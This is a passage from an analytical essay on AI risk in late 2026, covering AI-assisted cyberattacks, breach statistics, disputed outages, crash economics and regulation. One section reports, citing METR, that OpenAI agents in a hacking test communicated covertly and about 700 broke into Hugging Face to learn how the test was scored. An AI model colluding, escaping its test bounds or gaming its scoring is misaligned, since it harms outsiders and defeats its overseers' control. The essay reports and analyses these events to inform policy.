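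The NCSC stressed that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that their tools offered only what a typical attacker could already have obtained. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) goes further and argues that attacks were automatic long before AI. In 2017, the WannaCry worm reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers without anyone directing it from one to the next.

This is a good objection to the idea that speed itself is new. But a worm repeats the same attack everywhere, while the NCSC credited the AI tools with searching exhaustively and learning immediately from their failures. An old method can also do much more damage when more people can use it. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk users differed from low-risk users in how well they directed the AI, and no longer in technical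 skill. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, but it supports the view that misuse depends more on access than on expertise.

### Why incident counts can mislead

Japan has the most detailed figures for the autumn. They come from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a note on recent leaks of personal data through unauthorised access. The table adds a daily rate because the October figure covers only 16 days.

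| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of leaks affecting more than 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 10 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 8 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 5 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 17 |
| October (1–16) | 830 | 51.9 | 45 |

For comparison, firms filed 1,256 reports in all of the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The 260 million total is about twice Japan's population because it counts a person once for each leak that affects them.

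A count of incidents equals the number that happened times the share that somebody noticed and reported. If firms reported 10% of breaches one year and 20% the next, the count would double even if the number of breaches stayed the same. Reporting probably improved in October. On the 7th, the Personal Information Protection Commission issued a public notice to firms about large leaks, *「大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について（注意喚起）」の公表* (2026), and newspapers covered the subject heavily.

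Better reporting is unlikely to explain most of the rise, though. The daily rate grew more than ninefold between April and October, so reporting alone could explain the rise only if firms had reported no more than about 11% of breaches in April, although the rules required them to report. Large leaks are also harder to hide than small ones, so a new willingness to report should mostly have added small ones. But the daily number of leaks affecting more than 100,000 people grew about fivefold between September and October, as fast as the total.

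Double counting is a more serious problem. When a contractor loses its clients' data, both the contractor and each client may file a report, so one break-in at a firm with 100 clients could add 101 reports. Break-ins may therefore have increased much less than the reports counted in the table. The figures are also provisional and exclude banks and telecommunications firms, which report elsewhere.

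The commission does not record whether an attacker used AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), an analysis by the website Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, and the timing fits what British and American agencies saw. Security experts also blamed slow decisions inside Japanese organisations for the spread of the damage, according to News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses*.

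Counts can also be too low or too late. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen attacks grow in line with the number of software flaws AI was uncovering. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a rise that it dated to September. Anyone judging the trend from the evidence available in October would have missed it.

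The number of the most serious attacks may also stay flat for a while as low-skill attacks increase. The NCSC handled 204 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2025, about four a week, up from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the rate was still about the same in 2026, and that foreign governments were by then behind most of these attacks. Governments already employ skilled hackers, so a tool that replaces skill helps them less than it helps amateurs.

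Records of accidents and near misses are worse. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. As more countries set these up, the number of reports will rise even if AI becomes safer.

### Who should stop the harm

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the best place to prevent misuse is downstream of the model, where attackers try to use its output. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model often can't tell which requests are harmful. An email that persuades an employee to click a link could be marketing or the start of a fraud, and the wording might be the same in both cases, so only the sender knows which it is.

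They would therefore rely on email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, secure operating systems and staff training. For biological weapons, they would check purchases of the materials. They also warn that restricting models could backfire, because defenders would lose a tool for finding flaws in their systems while determined attackers built their own models.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for managing accidents downstream because careless use of AI mostly hurts the country or firm that allowed it, which gives it a reason to be careful. They compare this with nuclear power, where the danger to people nearby provoked a backlash that held the industry back in many countries. The incentive is weaker when it is hard to prove what caused the harm. They contrast transport, where a crash quickly damages the maker's reputation, with social media, where researchers still disagree about the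 harm. Chatbots look more like social media in this respect, since a court has to decide whether a conversation caused a suicide or only failed to prevent one.

The NCSC's findings support them on misuse. The agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It also said current tools are noisy enough on a network for defenders to detect easily, although quieter tools may follow.

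The main objection is that attackers can use a new tool without reorganising anything first. A factory owner needed a new building to get the full benefit of electric motors, and a hospital has to retrain staff before it can rely on AI, but a criminal only has to download the software.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises an explanation by Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, of why defenders are slower. An attacker knows at once whether an attack has worked, and this clear signal suits automatic tools. A defender often gets no such signal, because a quiet day may mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a defender works on live systems, where a bad update can shut down the business. A human therefore has to weigh each defensive step and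 take responsibility for it.

Defenders can still use AI, for instance to find weaknesses in their own systems and to spot attacks, as AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarising reports for human analysts. To balance speed and caution, the FBI recommended in December containing attacks automatically but requiring a person to approve payments, according to Constantin (2026) in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*.

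Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. Chismon's argument makes that timetable less reassuring. In cybersecurity, slow adoption by defenders leaves them exposed for longer, because attackers adopt on a different schedule. The argument does not count against Narayanan and Kapoor's choice of where to put the defences.

### The disputed outages of November

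In mid-November 2026 a communications failure grounded American flights for hours, bank customers had trouble reaching their accounts, and Microsoft's email service went down. Officials and journalists gave different explanations.

| Explanation | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| AI was behind the failures | Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, on Fox News |
| New technology overwhelmed old computer systems, and this was almost certainly not a cyberattack | Mullin, to reporters on 17 November |
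| Organisations rushed out updates to fix flaws that AI had found | Bank executives and National Security Agency sources, to Congress |
| Routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions, with no sign of a link or of attackers | Associated Press reporters on the causes, the Trump administration on the link |

*Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Mullin's remark on Fox News. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports the later remark and the testimony to Congress. The last row comes from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), which adds that Microsoft partly blamed a failed upgrade to its servers.

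These explanations conflict less than they seem to, since almost all of them attribute the outages to software changes and none of the later ones attributes them to an attack. They differ on whether AI caused so many changes at once. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, thinks the outages were probably unconnected, though the weaknesses behind them might be related. The evidence for a connection is second-hand and partly anonymous, but there was pressure to update. According to the NCSC's chief executive, the Linux project, whose software runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month that autumn.

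If the banks' explanation is right, the outages don't fit neatly into the sorting. They were accidents, since nobody intended them, but they didn't grow with adoption. AI got better at finding flaws, organisations rushed to fix them, and the rush caused outages that affected passengers and bank customers. Accidents of this kind arrive as AI capabilities improve, and they can affect people and firms that have never used AI.

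### Harm before release

In July 2026 one researcher working with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not put on general sale, found a serious weakness in HAWK, a method for digital signatures. Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message. HAWK's designers had built it to withstand future quantum computers, and it was a candidate to become an American standard. Experts had examined it for two years and missed the weakness. The model took 60 hours to find it and cost about $100,000 to run, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026).

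The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts the work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, or by a factor of roughly 18 billion billion.

Nobody was harmed, because HAWK was not yet in use, and its designers withdrew it the next day. The outcome was good because the people with the model wanted to publish the flaw. If thieves or a hostile government had found a similar flaw in a signature method that banks already used, they could have kept it secret. The harm would then have depended on who had access to one unreleased model, not on how many people used AI.

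OpenAI's agents caused a more direct incident the same month when they broke into Hugging Face, a real company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another were communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

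OpenAI had not set that aim, so the incident has one of the two marks of a loss of control. It lacks the other because the agents did not permanently escape their operators. The case still weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments for calling catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, one that research could still show to be zero. They argue that organisations test a system in less important settings before trusting it with anything serious, so a system that misreads its instructions would fail early. These agents did misbehave early, as the argument predicts, but the test itself harmed an outsider.

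Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, had reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Good security practice would probably have stopped most of these intrusions, which gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that ordinary security measures protect against misbehaving AI as well as against criminals.

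Existing defences may not stop stronger models. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC announced that two models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. The state sued four months after the break-in, whereas the first American law on locomotive boilers came about eighty years after steam railways opened there.

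### How experts rank the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025, about a year before the rise in attacks by people using AI agents. The experts rated 24 risks by the harm they expected over the next five years if organisations and governments added no new AI safeguards. The survey used the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts gave anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and revised their answers.

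The five most severe risks were dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. Dangerous capabilities had the highest chance of catastrophe in the published comparison of top risks that includes competition, at 21.5% against 16.6% for competition. In the study, a catastrophe meant an outcome such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

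Most of these risks depend on access or frontier capability, and none is mainly about accidents in everyday use. This fits the view that the worst harms need not wait for broad deployment. But the experts were asked only about 2025 to 2030, so they did not compare an early peak with a later one. A risk that grows slowly with adoption would rank low over those five years even if it did more harm by 2050.

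The probabilities look too high, or the threshold too low. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least 85%. The risks overlap a great deal, so the implied chance is lower, but still striking. The financial threshold may partly explain this. Americans reported $20.9 billion of internet crime losses in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, although AI scams made up only about 4% of the 2025 losses. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise beliefs and that the different kinds of catastrophe on their scale may not be equally bad.

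The ranking changed when the experts assumed that governments and firms would take practical precautions. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, environmental damage, and inequality and unemployment. Unemployment should follow the adoption clock, since firms have to use AI before it can replace their staff. Environmental damage depends partly on how many data centres investors pay for, so of the five it is the most closely tied to the financial clock.

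The experts judged AI users and the public most vulnerable, but gave developers, governments and regulators most of the responsibility for reducing the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor would give more of the work to those who deploy AI and those who defend against it. For open-weight models, the disagreement is mostly about what happens before release, because the developer can't recall the model afterwards.

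## How would a crash, and the reforms after it, move the peak?

A financial crash would affect AI risks only indirectly, by changing how much money developers have, what it costs to rent a chip, how fast firms adopt AI products and what politicians spend their time on. Some of these changes would raise a peak in harm or bring it forward, and others would lower or delay it.

A fall in share prices alone might barely move the peak, so the timings in the table are for a crash in which companies also cut spending on data centres for a year or more. These timings are rough judgements.

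| What a crash would do | Risk it affects most | Direction | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the training of stronger models | Loss of control, new kinds of misuse | Down | After a year or two |
| Make chips cheap to rent | Misuse | Up | Within months |
| Slow firms' spending on new AI products | Accidents | Down | Within a year |
| Push firms to replace staff with AI they already have | Accidents | Up | Within a year |
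| Cut spending on safety | All three | Up | Within months |
| Weaken AI companies' lobbying | All three | Down, if good rules follow | Years |

### Slower training

Todd thinks that if investment in computing power fell a long way and stayed down, AI capabilities would improve much more slowly during that time. Developers have improved models largely by using more chips each year, both to train them and to run the experiments that lead to better methods.

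Todd also gives two reasons the effect could be weak or late. The biggest cloud companies have steady income from other businesses, so their shares could crash without much change in what they build, though he finds this less plausible now that they borrow so much. Past investment has already paid for a lot of future growth in computing power, so cuts might take a couple of years to show, and by then further progress might have attracted new money.

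China offers a partial test of how a crash affects AI development. Its index of AI and technology shares had fallen by 40% by late October 2026, yet Chinese AI was still gaining world market share, as Baker (2026) points out in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*. On 4 November, China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model at the time. Developers evidently did not stop when their shares fell. But the money for that model was probably in place before the fall, and the Chinese index had been worth only $1.2 trillion, less than a quarter of Nvidia's value. An American crash of the same depth would remove far more money.

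Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how long a slowdown in spending would delay progress. They use METR's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model starts from

Y = F(A × C)

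where Y is the time horizon, C is the computing power used in training and A is a multiplier for better methods. Methods improve when researchers run experiments, which also need computing power, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In the long run, A then grows in proportion to the growth in computing power for experiments. If training and experiments both grow at the rate g, the result is

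growth rate of Y = s × (1 + m) × g

Here s is how strongly the time horizon responds to effective training power, and m is how strongly methods respond to experiments. Both are constants, so halving g halves the time horizon's growth rate and lengthens its doubling time from seven months to fourteen. Moving from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working month requires about 4.4 doublings, which takes about two and a half years at the old pace and about five at the slower pace.

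To check that s is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On a logarithmic scale the points lay close to a straight line, with some flattening among the largest models. They then applied their model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which spending growth slows from about 2028. In the result, AI reaches month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years. OpenAI projects a slowdown from very fast growth, and a crash could be sharper.

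The four-year delay is probably too long, though, because the model treats computing power as the only limit on better methods. It therefore rules out AI doing enough of the research to speed up progress without more chips. METR's study of Anthropic in 2026 found that AI was behind most of the recent acceleration there, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If AI helps researchers get more out of each experiment, cutting the number of experiments would slow progress less than the model implies.

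The slowdown might also be uneven. *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, raises the possibility that a company with enough cash and conviction could buy chips at a fraction of their cost and speed up its own research. The average developer would then slow down while the leader kept going, and the leader's pace matters more for loss of control.

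### What the chips would leave behind

British railway track and American fibre stayed useful long after their investors had lost money. Perez doubts that AI data centres will do the same. She told Transformer that earlier infrastructure mattered because it opened up markets, whereas an AI data centre adds production capacity, like a very expensive steel plant. AI companies reach their customers over the existing internet.

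Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, makes a more practical objection in the same article. Builders expect AI data centres to last perhaps three to five years, and the chips are poor at most other work. Many sites are also in remote areas where power and land are cheap, and the distance slows responses to users. One reader replied that the distance hardly matters. A signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to start answering.

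The chips last longer than Greenstein's figure suggests, but the rent they can earn falls quickly. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google's cloud service retired its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, although they still worked. One American university computing centre had to replace fewer than 1% of its AI chips a year.

| Nvidia chip | Early rent per hour | Rent per hour in 2026 | Cost of keeping it running, per hour |
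|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $4.10 (2020) | $1.02 to $1.58 | About $0.40 |
| H100 | Over $8 (2023) | $2.75 (September) | About $0.40 |

A working chip becomes worthless when its rent no longer covers its running costs. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's technology policy centre CITP, makes this point about the H100, and the centre's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that competition from newer chips can make a three-year-old chip obsolete. Nvidia's Blackwell chips run models four to five times as fast as the H100.

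So far, old chips have held their value better than that argument implies. One-year contracts for the H100 fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025 but were back up to $2.35 by March 2026. In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s, a 2020 design, until 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. But these deals were made during a boom, when chips were scarce. And as Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, the fact that old chips still work does not prove that buying them was a good investment.

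By Zeoli's figures, owners in a crash would keep renting out a chip as long as it earned more than about $0.40 an hour, and would otherwise switch it off. H100 rents could therefore fall to about a seventh of their September level, and anyone with a credit card could use the chips at that price. If chips run for seven to nine years, those installed in 2026 would last until about 2033 to 2035. That is much shorter than the life of railway track, but long enough for several years of cheap misuse. The buildings and power connections would last longer, though they account for only about a quarter of a data centre's cost.

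The trained models will outlast the chips, since a copy of an open-weight model never wears out. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) argues that demand for these models keeps older chips useful. Ornn, which sells data on computing prices, found that the cheapest suitable open-weight model cost about a fifth as much per task as a comparable closed model. Running one on rented chips cost $0.12 to $0.35 per million tokens of output (roughly 750,000 English words).

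At that price, computing is already a trivial expense for a fraudster sending convincing emails, so a crash would change little. It would matter more for hackers whose AI agents work for hours on each target. The attacks on Firefox that Epoch AI tested in October cost roughly $1,000 each, and cheaper chips would let more people afford them.

A crash might also slow the release of new open-weight models, since investors would be less willing to fund models that are given away. The public would then wait longer for each new capability. But a bankrupt developer's creditors might sell its private models to the highest bidder.

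### Safety budgets, credibility and lobbying

Firms that run short of money cut whatever does not soon pay for itself. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) expects the big technology companies to halt data centres, lay off staff and pause research. Safety research would be easy to cut, because customers can judge how clever a chatbot is more easily than how safe it is. Donations to AI safety would probably shrink too, because some of the largest donors own shares in AI companies.

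Businesses that buy AI would also be under pressure, and Ramzanali expects them to keep using it where it saves money and to replace more of their staff with it in a recession. A hospital that could no longer afford enough pharmacists might let software handle routine prescriptions, with fewer pharmacists left to catch the software's mistakes. Under the peak condition, a crash that slowed safety work as much as adoption would delay the peak in accidents without lowering it.

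Cheap chips could offset some of the damage. The smaller cloud companies and the ventures that own data centres might go bankrupt, and Ramzanali proposes that governments buy their data centres at a discount and run them as a public cloud. The United States already has a pilot scheme that gives researchers computing time. A public cloud would help safety researchers who lack computing power, but it would not replace lost salaries.

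A crash could also discredit people who had warned of danger, because they and investors both say that AI will soon be extremely powerful. Some sceptics already treat the warnings as evidence of financial trouble. In September 2026, after two former Anthropic employees and the company's chief executive warned publicly of grave risks, Howell (2026), in *Time is running out for the AI house of cards*, read the warnings as a sign of desperation in a failing business. That inference is weak because share prices reflect expected profits, and a model that is cheap to copy can be both unprofitable and dangerous.

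Some campaigners nevertheless think the months after a crash would be the best time to pass binding rules, because AI companies would have less money for lobbying and fewer allies in government. The financial rules that followed the Great Depression, which the historian Margaret O'Mara mentions in Transformer's article, are a precedent. Perez likewise expects the rules that bring a technology under control to come at the turning point.

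But the reforms people are preparing for an AI crash deal mostly with money and jobs. In Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, the campaign group Open Markets Institute urges politicians to prepare to refuse rescues. Baker reports that progressive members of the House of Representatives have drawn up principles for a crash, with no bailouts at the top. Ramzanali's list, the longest, includes limits on AI companies' investments in one another, wider unemployment insurance and a law to separate companies that develop AI from those that own data centres. Only his proposal for a new agency to regulate AI and digital markets comes close to addressing the risks of misuse, accidents and loss of control.

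A crash harms investors and workers, so one would expect the reforms that follow to protect them. Safety laws for railways and cars came decades after the financial crashes in those industries, in response to deaths. Ramzanali warns that Congress tends to shelve broad reforms when it has to act quickly, so a crash would probably help only rules already drafted.

### Adapting to capabilities that have spread

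Most proposals for controlling dangerous AI try to change which models developers build or who can use them. Neither approach works once a model is public. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, therefore call for more "societal adaptation", which means reducing the expected harm from a capability, given how far it has already spread. In the peak condition, adaptation makes harm per use fall faster without requiring fewer people to use AI.

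"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides the path to harm into five steps: developers build a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes a first harm, and that harm has wider consequences. Adaptation can interrupt the last three steps, through avoidance, defence and remedy respectively. For an attack on a power grid, avoidance would mean deterring the attackers, for example through agreements between countries to prosecute them. Defence would mean finding and fixing weaknesses in the grid's software before the attackers do. Remedy would mean giving hospitals backup generators and practising how to restart the grid.

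Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which governments and others identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. They call a society's capacity to do this its resilience. The cycle started early when two American research agencies paid to strengthen critical software because they expected AI to get better at finding flaws. It was very slow for smoking, where societies took decades to act on the evidence. Fast progress in AI leaves less time for each round, and an irreversible harm may leave no chance to try again.

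Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for the time it takes widely available models to catch up with the best ones. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Attackers need a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to break into a water company, and the cost of reaching that level keeps falling.

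She compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a field, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that real nuclear controls have taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and could be enforced only because weapons need enriched uranium.

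Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying the public release of dangerous capabilities, or forecasters could do so by identifying those capabilities sooner. Suppose open-weight models take six months to match a new hacking ability. Defenders would have six months to prepare if they learned of it when the first model appeared, and thirty months if they foresaw it two years earlier. Toner would use the time to train the people who run critical infrastructure, apply the best models to defence, check orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment against epidemics.

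A crash would slow the training of stronger models, leaving more time to prepare for capabilities that do not exist yet, but not for those already in public models. Governments might waste the extra time, since a crash would make the danger seem less urgent.

Toner does not extend the argument to loss of control. Societies have long experience with people misusing new tools, but she thinks they have none with machines more capable than people. Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptations for a gradual loss of control, such as requiring a person to approve important decisions. These depend on the system complying with the person's decision, so they would be much weaker against an AI system that works around its operators.

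### A model of lagging institutions

If rules arrive late, it matters whether governments should start sooner or work faster. Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, compares the two with a simple model based partly on Perez's turning point. One S-shaped curve represents the spread of the technology and another the spread of rules. Harm, which Kim calls the social burden, is the gap between them added up over time. With t as the number of years since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the curves are

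technology = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.386 × (t − 1)))

rules = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−n × (t − L − D ÷ 2)))

L is the delay before the rules begin to take effect, and D is how long they take to go from 10% to 90% coverage. The steepness of the second curve is set by n, which equals 4.394 ÷ D. Kim takes L and D from the European Union's AI Act, which came into force 1.67 years after ChatGPT's release and was due to apply generally two years after that. Putting these dates into the formulas gives the following percentages.

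| End of November | Spread of the technology | Spread of the rules | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50.0 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 2024 | 80.0 | 18.7 | 61.3 |
| 2025 | 94.1 | 67.4 | 26.7 |
| 2026 | 98.5 | 94.9 | 3.6 |

The total gap is equivalent to about 1.5 years of the technology being everywhere with no rules. Starting a year earlier cuts the gap by 64.2%, and halving the rollout to one year cuts it by 30.3%. Kim concludes that governments should start with soft rules, such as guidelines, instead of waiting for a perfect law.

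Starting a year earlier cuts the gap more than halving the rollout does, almost entirely because the rollout is assumed to take two years. Starting a year earlier moves the midpoint of the rules curve by a full year, while halving a two-year rollout moves it by half a year. If the rules took six years to spread and nothing else changed, starting a year earlier would cut the gap by about 27% and halving the rollout would cut it by about 43%. The two are about equal when the rollout takes four years. Many safety rules take longer than that, so the case for generally favouring an early start is weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

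The technology curve is a bigger problem. Kim sets its speed from the computing power used to train AI models, which doubled about every six months, and assumes that all of this growth turns into effects on society. Training compute is a poor measure of how many people use AI or what they use it for. The curve has AI halfway through its spread one year after ChatGPT and almost fully spread by late 2026, when 16% of American employees used AI daily. The model also puts the widest gap between technology and rules in the autumn of 2024 and has rules nearly caught up by November 2026, when AI-assisted cyberattacks were rising sharply.

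Kim acknowledges that the figures rest on theoretical assumptions, not a fit to historical data. The model doesn't include a crash, although Perez's turning point inspired it. Delaying the technology curve by a year is a crude way to add one, and it cuts the gap by about 57%. But if the crash also delayed the rules by a year, because governments were occupied with rescuing banks, that gain would disappear. Whether a crash helps therefore depends on which curve it delays more, which the model can't determine.

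### Rules in December 2026

Efforts to regulate AI began before any crash. The European Union passed its AI Act during the boom, and the act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. In November 2025, still during the boom, the European Commission proposed to postpone the act's rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months. At the first in-depth discussion of AI among EU leaders, on 13 November 2026, the Commission's president spoke of spending about €30 billion on large computing centres, Xinhua reported.

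By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none was law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

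International efforts are weaker. On 23 November the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, Al Jazeera reported. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web.

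These efforts are some evidence that serious regulation doesn't have to wait for a turning point, although in America and at the United Nations they are still proposals. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until mid-2028, 18 months later. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading models, so a dangerous capability that first appeared on the day the law passed would have been available to anyone for about a year before most of the law took effect.
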